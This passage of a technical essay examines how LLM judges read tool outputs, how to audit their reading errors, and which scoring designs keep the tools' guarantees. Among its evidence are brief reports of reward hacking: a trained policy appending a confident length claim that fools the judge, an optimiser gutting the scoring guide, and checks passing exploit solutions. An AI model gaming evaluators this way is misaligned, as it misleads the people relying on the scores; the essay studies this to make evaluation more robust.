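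Scores near 100% leave little room for reading errors, but the tool outputs were unusually easy to read. In Li and colleagues' published example, the calculator's output begins with a statement that the calculations are incorrect, so the judge doesn't have to compare any numbers. For weather questions, the researchers took the right answer from the weather service and altered it to make the wrong one, so Themis only had to see which answer matched the service's output.

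Themis may not always have needed to read the tool's output. The ordinary reward model could not look up the weather, yet it chose the right answer 83.5% of the time, so many wrong answers must have been recognisable without the tool. With the calculator, Themis chose correctly in six more of the 154 pairs than the ordinary model did.

The ablations (versions with a part left out) changed the judge's training but not the information available to it. Themis still received the tool's output after Li and colleagues stopped training it to predict such outputs. For most tools, accuracy hardly changed. It fell sharply only on questions that needed two tools in a row, such as the weather in a city some days after a given date. To answer that question, the judge has to take a date from the calendar's output and put it into the weather call. If it misreads the date, the error looks like a faulty weather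 call. The ablation doesn't show whether such misreadings caused the drop.

The high scores also didn't carry over to other data. Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on several of their own datasets, where it agreed with the reference labels 48.0% to 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Themis's code tool needs unit tests that most of those datasets lack, and Findeis and colleagues say their own setup may have been at fault.

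### From "Sunny" to "Raining"

Li and colleagues also tested more directly whether Themis bases its decisions on tool output. They selected cases in which Themis had told the right answer from the wrong one, and then changed the output. One question asked about the weather in New York on June 24, 2023. The right answer and the weather service's output were both "Sunny". They changed the output to "Raining", which made "Sunny" the wrong answer. They report that accuracy fell only marginally after such changes, and conclude that the judge's predictions align closely with tool output.

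Changing the tool's output while keeping the response fixed is the right kind of test, and this is the only such test in the published work on these three judges. But Li and colleagues don't report the size of the decrease, and selecting only successful cases makes the judge look more faithful than it is.

Suppose a judge follows a correct output in 60 of 100 pairs and ignores it in the other 40, where it guesses and is right half the time. It gets 80 pairs right, and in 60 of those, or 75%, it followed the output. If the test uses only these 80 pairs and the judge sticks to its guesses, the judge will appear to follow the output 75% of the time instead of the true 60%, because the selection removes the pairs where ignoring or misreading the output led to a mistake.

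The weather example is also a very simple reading task. A judge that can compare "Raining" with "Sunny" may still misread a log in which one of twelve tests failed because a server was down.

### Why accuracy can't locate the error

Even in a very simple model, many combinations of tool error and reading error fit the same accuracy. Suppose that the tool's result points to the better response with probability $t$ and the judge reads it correctly with probability $r$. If the two errors are independent, a misreading of a wrong result gives the right verdict by luck, and the accuracy is

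$$tr + (1-t)(1-r).$$

The Apple agent's 72% score on programming pairs could come from a judge that reads a perfect tool correctly 72% of the time, a judge that perfectly reads a tool that is right 72% of the time, or a judge and tool that are each right about 83% of the time. In the first case the developers should improve the judge, and in the second they should improve the tests.

Comparing a judge's accuracy with and without tools doesn't isolate reading errors, because access to a tool changes every step at once. The average can also hide changes in both directions. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two conditions item by item, though for models that answer questions, not judges. GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, and its average factuality score rose from 0.61 to 0.76 when it had to use web search. But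 32% of the 150 descriptions that were already good without search got worse, while 44% of the other 350 improved.

Such losses can occur even when the tool is exact, so bad search results are not the only possible cause. Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a calculator for word problems with large numbers. When the model decided whether to use the calculator, it called it on 97% of the problems and solved 2%. It solved 14% when they capped its calls at 20% of the problems. They attribute the failures to the model's poor integration of the calculator, but this can include writing bad expressions as well as misreading results.

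Inspecting failed judgments gets closer to the answer, but it misses misreadings that still led to a correct verdict. Varying how much the judge reasons doesn't isolate reading errors either, because the amount of reasoning can affect every step. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5-mini's average F1 score was 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

In *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 used more than 15 tools to check commentary on chess moves. The tools report such things as where a piece stands and which squares it attacks. The paper reports that the judge sometimes rejected valid claims because it misinterpreted a tool's output, but gives no rate.

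Counting how often the judge misreads the tool's output would be fairly easy, because the judge splits each comment into small claims and checks them with specific tool calls. In one example, the claim is that a queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4. The tool lists the squares that the queen attacks, and b4 isn't among them. A fixed rule could derive the correct verdict from that list, for comparison with the judge's.

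### A log that locates errors

To audit reading errors, we need a record of the requirement the judge chose to test, the exact tool call with any text copied into it, the output as the judge received it, and everything the judge wrote after that, through its verdict.

Raters should count only tool calls that appear in the execution record, as *ToolFailBench* requires, because some models write text in their answers that merely looks like a tool call. Its raters also give separate marks from 0 to 3 for choosing the right tool and arguments, and for staying faithful to the result. A single mark would hide the failure of a judge that writes excellent calls but ignores the results.

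The auditor should check the program that extracts verdicts before attributing errors to the judge. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, the source of the parsing bug described earlier, everything could be regraded in minutes because the transcripts had been stored.

When a program can check a requirement, the auditor can work out both the true result and what the recorded output implies. The following table shows both for a poem that is too short.

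| Recorded output | Judge's verdict | Where to look for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Fail | No visible error |
| Too short | Pass | The reading |
| Long enough | Pass | The call or the tool, followed by adoption |
| Long enough | Fail | The call or the tool; the judge either caught the error or misread the output by luck |

The first row can be misleading, because a judge that ignores the counter and fails the poem on its own estimate leaves the same record as one that reads the count correctly. The auditor has to change something to tell them apart.

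### Measuring the two reading rates

The most direct experiment stops the judge just after its call, replaces the output and lets it continue. In the notation used for TIR-Judge, the auditor samples the rest of the run from

$$J(x \oplus s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o'),$$

where $o'$ is the replacement output. For the eucalyptus poem, the auditor could supply 321 in some runs and 361 in others. The prompt, the poem, the judge's earlier reasoning and its code are identical in all of them, so a systematic difference in verdicts must come from the output.

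Among runs where the tool returns a passing output, the share that end in a pass estimates $a$. Among runs where it returns a failing output, the share that end in a pass estimates $b$. These are the two reading rates in the product formula for combined errors. The auditor should measure them separately for good and bad responses, because the judge's own opinion of the poem can affect both. If the judge calls the tool again to check the first result, the second output has to match the replacement, or the judge will see the true count.

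A judge may have good reason to doubt a replaced output. The poem has 321 words, so a judge that rejects a count of 361 is right, even though the experiment records a failure to follow the tool. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the true count of 321 and changing the requirement, so that the prompt asks for at least 350 words in half of the runs and at least 300 in the other half. The correct verdict then changes while the output stays true. The auditor also has to change any mention of the old limit in the judge's earlier reasoning.

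A further condition helps separate misreading the count from overruling it. The auditor shows the judge only the requirement and the count, without the poem, and asks whether the count meets the requirement. If the judge answers correctly but gives the opposite verdict in the full run, it can read the output, and something else in the full run must have changed its decision.

Suppose the judge passes the poem in 10 of 200 runs with a failing tool output. The estimate of $b$ is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 9.0% (by Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions). If the judge also passes the poem in 194 of 200 runs with a passing output, the estimate of $a$ is 97%, and the estimate of $a-b$ is 0.92, plus or minus about 0.04.

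The interval for $b$ is still too wide for some purposes. As calculated earlier, a judge that picks the best of many responses, only 10% of which are good, would need a $b$ of about 0.6% or less for 95% of its choices to be good. An auditor using this method would need about 640 runs with failing outputs, and no misreadings among them, to show that $b$ is that low.

These figures assume independent runs. Ten runs on each of 20 poems provide less information than one run on each of 200, because a judge that misreads the output for a poem once will probably misread it again. If the correlation between runs on the same poem were 0.3, the 200 runs would provide as much information as about 54 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 14%. Using many responses and prompts is therefore better than using many repetitions.

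### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

Once an audit has measured a judge's error rates, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 can correct the judge's overall pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the ways in which a judge can give a pass. If $\theta$ is the true share of good responses, and the judge passes good responses at rate $G$ and bad ones at rate $B$, its overall pass rate is

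$$p = G\theta + B(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - B}{G - B}.$$

Papers on LLM judges, including *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), usually write the same formula in terms of sensitivity ($G$) and specificity ($1-B$). The denominator is the judge's discrimination.

In an earlier example, the tool was perfect and a judge with reading rates $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.05$ passed 142 of 1,000 responses. The correction gives $(0.142-0.05)/0.92 = 0.10$, which is the true share of good responses. If the tool is imperfect, correcting only for $a$ and $b$ gives the share of responses that the tool passed. To recover the share of good responses, the auditor needs $G$ and $B$ for the whole process, which requires a sample with trustworthy labels.

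The correction can be large when errors are rare. In Hebbar and colleagues' chess study, GPT-5.4 also wrote commentary using the tools, and the judge marked 9.2% of the commentary's small claims as false. If the judge rejected 5% of true claims and accepted 5% of false ones, the real rate of false claims would be 4.7%. Those error rates are hypothetical, but about half of the reported errors could be the judge's own.

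*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an LLM judge that decided whether items from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. On labelled examples, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. The formula gives a negative number if the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, because 3.2% is the rate at which it mislabels dissimilar pairs. The researchers replaced negative results with zero. To calculate confidence intervals, they varied the two measured error rates and resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related.

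The corrected pass rate becomes more uncertain as the judge's discrimination falls. An error of 2 percentage points in the observed pass rate becomes 2.2 points after correction if discrimination is 0.92, and 10 points if it is 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for judges with low discrimination. It also notes that reusing measured error rates for a new model's responses is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on those responses.

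The formula corrects an average and can't identify which verdicts are wrong. It also doesn't help a policy trained with GRPO, at least if the same correction applies to every response. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which cancels the subtraction of $B$ and the division by $G-B$ and leaves the training signal unchanged.

Training can also make the measured rates out of date. In the earlier example, where the policy learned to end its responses with a confident statement of their length, an audit before training would have found $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.059$. After training, the judge passed about 91% of responses, because the statement made it misread most of the failing counts. With the old rates, the correction would estimate that 93% of responses were good, when the true share was 10%.

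## Which designs keep the tool's guarantees?

An audit shows how often a judge misreads or overrules its tool, but the design around the judge determines how much such an error can change the score. The table shows how five designs handle the eucalyptus poem, which has 321 words where the prompt requires 350. The designs are ordered so that each gives the learned judge less discretion than the one before.

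| Design | What happens to the poem | Guarantee kept | Error that remains | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge reads freely | The judge receives 321 and can still pass the poem | Only the log of the call | Misreading, overruling and bad calls | None |
| 2. The judge cites the output in fixed fields | It must state the limit, the count, whether the poem meets the limit, and a score | A program can match the quoted count to the log | A wrong conclusion from a correct quotation | A longer answer and a parser |
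| 3. A rule blocks scores that contradict the output | Code compares 321 with 350 and refuses a pass | Soundness, where the tool and the rule are sound | False fails by the tool or the rule | Writing the rule |
| 4. Conflicts go elsewhere | If the judge passes the poem, a rerun, a second judge or a person decides | None automatically | Errors that the tool and the judge share | More calls, or a person's time |
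| 5. A model writes the check and code computes the score | A program counts the words, compares them with 350 and returns 0 | Exactness and determinism, relative to the program | A wrong check, repeated for every response | Writing and testing a check for each prompt |

### What a citation can enforce

Themis and TIR-Judge both interpret the tool's output freely. If such a judge also had to quote the count, a program could check the quoted number against the log and catch the judge replacing 321 with its own estimate of 392. The judge could still quote 321 and mark the requirement as met. That contradiction would be easy to find afterwards, but the second design doesn't prevent it.

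The order of the fields in a judge's output may matter too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on commercial systems in which one model rewrites prompts and a judge scores the results. One judge, which ran no tools, rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. Its exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when it had to give its reasons before the score instead of after it, under the same scoring instructions. The gain was five directories in a single run, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

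The program that parses fixed fields can also introduce errors. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimising model replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning the expected fields, and the parser silently entered a 3 for each one. Because human ratings lay closer to 3 than to the judge's original scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken prompt. A parser should therefore record a missing field as a missing verdict instead of filling in a default score.

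### A rule with the last word

Wahi's remedy is to let a fixed check override the judge's approval but never let the judge override the check's rejection. The judge in that system approves edits to prompts, but the same ordering works for responses. In the notation of the product formula, it sets $b$, the chance that the judge passes a response the tool failed, to zero. The discrimination becomes

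$$D = a(u-v).$$

For the earlier judge with $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.05$, and the tool with $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.10$, the rule raises discrimination from 0.78 to 0.82. If 10% of responses are good, the share of passed responses that are good rises from 42% to 51%. With a perfect tool, that share rises from 68% to 100%. A good response that the tool fails still fails under the rule.

In about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi's fixed checks blocked or reversed 13 edits. The judge had approved six of these, and the system reversed them only after measured performance fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others exceeded the rule's limit of one added example, although the instructions to the model that wrote them allowed three. Wahi doesn't report how often the checks blocked good edits. The checks use almost no tokens, while the judge's review uses thousands and rerunning a test suite uses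 millions.

If the judge scores from 1 to 10, designers must also define which scores contradict the tool's output. One option is to cap the score, for example at 4 when a poem is too short. Wahi proposes such caps for code but has not tested them.

A rule can also rank two kinds of evidence. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that check the work of AI agents, and told the models not to let a conversation override a database when the database can settle the question. One banking task required the agent to verify a customer's identity. The researchers removed the call that recorded the verification and left the rest of the conversation intact. The program written with the instruction failed the attempt, while one written without it still passed the attempt because the customer had given a date of birth.

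Rules are especially well suited to numerical comparisons. Zhang, Bai and colleagues audited the judge model in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. The judge's prompt allows numbers to differ from the reference by up to 5%, but the judge failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40. Once the two numbers are known, one line of code can compare them without either error.

### Sending conflicts elsewhere

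A rule always selects the tool's answer. The fourth design leaves the decision to an arbiter, which helps only if the arbiter is more accurate on conflicts than the tool is. In the earlier example with a 95% accurate tool and an 80% accurate judge, the tool is right in 83% of conflicts, and a perfect arbiter would raise overall accuracy to 99%.

If the judge misunderstands the prompt in 4% of cases and bases its tool calls on that misunderstanding, the arbiter must be right in more than 95% of conflicts to improve accuracy. A second LLM judge is unlikely to be right that often, especially if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Even a perfect arbiter would raise accuracy only from 95% to 95.8%, because cases where the tool and the judge make the same mistake never reach it.

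Rerunning the word counter returns 321 again. Rerunning the judge can show that its verdict is unstable, but not which verdict is right. The MCP-Atlas judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, even at temperature zero. The closest test of a combined system is *AgentTrust* (2026), which concerns the safety of agents' actions. It reports that adding a judge that intervenes only when confident raised accuracy from 95.4% for rules alone to 98.3%.

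### Checks written by a model

In the fifth design, a model writes a program and the program's result is the score, so no learned judge has to interpret it. Any errors the model makes are in the program, where they recur on every response that triggers them, but anyone can read and test the code.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that 19 models wrote for 222 tasks in which an agent calls functions, changes an application's state or repairs code. The models received the task and its environment but no reference solution. The researchers ran the checks on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the checks accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra had the highest discrimination in the common setup, 0.62. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.66 when it ran in Claude Code, its developer's agent software.

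These averages combine good checks with useless ones. In detailed records for nine models, checks that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of the false fails. In separate runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checks rejected every solution. Such checks have a discrimination of zero, so the others must have averaged between 0.85 and 0.91, compared with about 0.6 for the whole set. Trying each check on one known good solution would therefore identify the checks that cause most of the false fails.

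The models often failed to do this themselves. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless lookup, and its check rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had used all its allowed program runs before it saw any valid solution pass. Yin and colleagues examined 16 checks with unjustified conditions, chosen to explain known failures. In eight cases the model never saw a valid solution pass, and in the other eight it tested only solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. Similarly, a model that assumes every poem has a title might test its word counter only on poems with titles, and so miss that the counter drops the first line of any poem without one.

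Zhang, Bai and colleagues built Veritas to help models write better checks. It gives the model a list of the evidence the check will receive, a library of 19,603 domain rules to consult where they apply, and nine principles for writing checks. The researchers compared it with seven general-purpose agent programs, all running the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and counted missing verdicts as errors. Veritas scored highest on all four benchmarks with executable tests. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 0.47 and the best alternative scored 0.39.

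Yet its Terminal-Bench checks accepted only 15 of 33 reference solutions (45%). They rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of invalid attempts made by truncating or corrupting a reference solution. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of 189 attempts lacked one. The result comes from one run with one model, and kappa rose to 0.68 when Qwen3.7-Plus wrote the checks. Still, checks with this error rate would grade individual responses poorly.

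A check that fails every response in a group would do less harm in GRPO training. All the rewards would be equal, so the policy would learn nothing from them, and the main loss would be a wasted prompt. Recurring false passes remain more dangerous. In VerifierBench, the checks accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of solutions designed to exploit gaps in them, depending on which model wrote the checks.

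Official checks also have faults, and are more often too lenient than too strict. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the reference solutions of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with handwritten checks, and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. A program that reads output by fixed rules can also misread it, and will repeat the error every time. Yin and colleagues excluded all 37 of their initial Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

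Labelled examples offer a way to find such faults before a check goes into use. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with several sets of Python checks written by an LLM and test them on responses already labelled good or bad. At each step, the system chooses the set $n$ with the highest value of

$$F_1(n) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t(n)}} - \beta|V(n)| + \gamma H(n).$$

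The first term measures how well the checks predict the labels. The second favours sets that the search has rarely selected for revision, where $T$ counts all selections so far and $t(n)$ counts those of set $n$. The third penalises the number of checks, $|V(n)|$. $H(n)$ is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the good responses and more than half of the bad ones, so a set that rejects everything doesn't get this bonus. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ vary by task. One LLM call diagnoses the chosen set's errors, and another writes up to three revised sets.

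After 20 steps, the final sets contained one to six checks. When Gemini-3.1 Pro wrote the checks, F1 rose from 55.6 to 96.4 on function-calling tasks and from 29.4 to 81.5 on IFBench. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, F1 stayed at 37.8 on programming problems. These scores come from the same labelled responses that the search used, so they probably overstate how well the checks work elsewhere. On another model's responses to the same tasks, Gemini's checks scored 74.3 on function calling and 79.5 on IFBench. GPT-5.4's function-calling checks scored 85.1 on the original responses but only 49.7 on the other model's.

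AutoPyVerifier still relies partly on a learned reader, because an LLM extracts the fields the checks need, such as the final answer, from the response. As in the mixed category of *AGENTIF*, this LLM can extract the wrong text before an exact check runs.

### Test results and learned scores in software repair

Software repair provides the clearest comparison of learned scores with tests, because researchers can evaluate the same attempted repairs with both. In *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt, and 64.4% with at least one of the 26.

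To choose among the attempts, an execution-based verifier ran existing tests and new tests written by another agent, and counted how many of the new ones passed. An execution-free verifier, a 14-billion-parameter model, read the agent's final code change and its log of thoughts, actions and tool outputs, then estimated the probability that the change was correct. This second verifier ran nothing, so it was a free reader of output from another model's tool calls.

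The tests led to a correct choice on 43.7% of tasks, and the learned verifier led to one on 42.8%. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct changes from the incorrect ones. A few tests passed incorrect changes and failed correct ones.

The learned verifier appeared to rely on the agent's own account of its work. A version that saw only the code change, without the agent's log, chose correctly on 37.6% of tasks, even though the change alone determines whether the repair works. For one incorrect attempt that the verifier passed, Jain and colleagues found that the model's attention was highest on the agent's statements that it had implemented a fix and that the fix worked. This evidence isn't conclusive, because removing the log also removes real test results, and attention doesn't establish what caused a verdict.

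Jain and colleagues combined the two verifiers by adding their scores:

$$s_k = E_k + L_k.$$

$E_k$ is the number of new tests that change $k$ passes, and $L_k$ is the learned probability, between 0 and 1. Only the changes with the highest learned scores are eligible, and existing tests then filter this shortlist. Passing one more test adds a full point, so $L_k$ can break ties but can't reverse a difference in the test counts. The combination chose correctly on 51.0% of tasks, 7 to 8 percentage points more than either verifier alone. Without the shortlist, it chose correctly on 49.8%. The shortlist probably helps by limiting the damage from bad tests.

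Newer learned verifiers are much stronger on the same benchmark. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one that reads logs of up to 256,000 tokens. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, while the best test-based verifier reached 67.6%. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts a test report without running any tests. With eight attempts, the model raised another agent's result from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% for R2E-Gym's learned verifier. A predicted report lacks the exactness of a real test run, but these results show that a good learned verifier can be more accurate than weak tests.

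In training, Shum and colleagues still got the best result by combining the learned score with test results. Their reward was the learned score plus 1 if the tests passed, plus 0 if they failed, or minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A change that passed the tests therefore never earned less than one that failed them, while the learned score distinguished between changes with the same test result. The policy trained on this reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. With only the learned score, the policy improved faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the combined reward.

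### The case for a free reader

Fixed checks often fail good work because of its form, even when a judge could read it. One of Wahi's systems required at least 50% overlap between the words an agent quoted from a contract and those in the reference. The rule failed agents that quoted only the sentence that mattered, although human reviewers accepted such quotations. In another case, a prompt change made an agent return its findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed on correct answers.

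Fixed rules can't judge a poem's beauty, and turning such a requirement into something countable can reward the wrong thing. A program that counted approving adjectives would be exact and deterministic, but a policy could satisfy it with a list of them.

The strongest argument for letting a judge interpret tool output freely is that a judge that also sees the task can object to a bad test. A fixed rule can't detect that a test is bad and enforces it as strictly as a good one. Shum and colleagues point out that tests taken from real repositories are sometimes unrelated to the problem they are supposed to check. A reference answer in one of Wahi's test sets required agents to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation.

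The same freedom lets the judge excuse real faults. Wahi's code judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the library's error handling as defensive. A judge can raise useful objections without being able to change the score. For example, it could report that the word count includes the title. The system could then correct the call and run the counter again, so the new verdict would still follow from a count.

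### When to use each design

Free reading suits responses whose quality is mostly subjective, and tasks where the available tests are known to be poor. When such a judge uses tools, adding citations is nearly always worthwhile because it takes so little effort. Citations help most with long logs, where a person would otherwise have to search for the evidence behind a verdict.

A blocking rule is the better choice when a requirement is exact and false passes do more harm than false fails, as when developers use a judge to train a policy or pick the best of many responses. They should first measure how many good responses the rule would block. Sending conflicts to a person makes sense when mistakes are serious and conflicts are few, as in the final grading of a model. This may be impractical during training, which can require far more scores than people could review.

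Model-written checks are most useful when many responses share a prompt and a few known good and bad responses are available for testing. They use a lot of compute for a single response. On conversational tasks, Veritas used about 1.7 million input tokens per check, though most came from a cache.

These designs can also be combined for one prompt. For the eucalyptus poem, code could count the words and cap the score if there were fewer than 350, while a judge assessed the writing and chose a score below the cap. If a good poem were 29 words short, the judge could give it a 2 or a 4, but not an 8.
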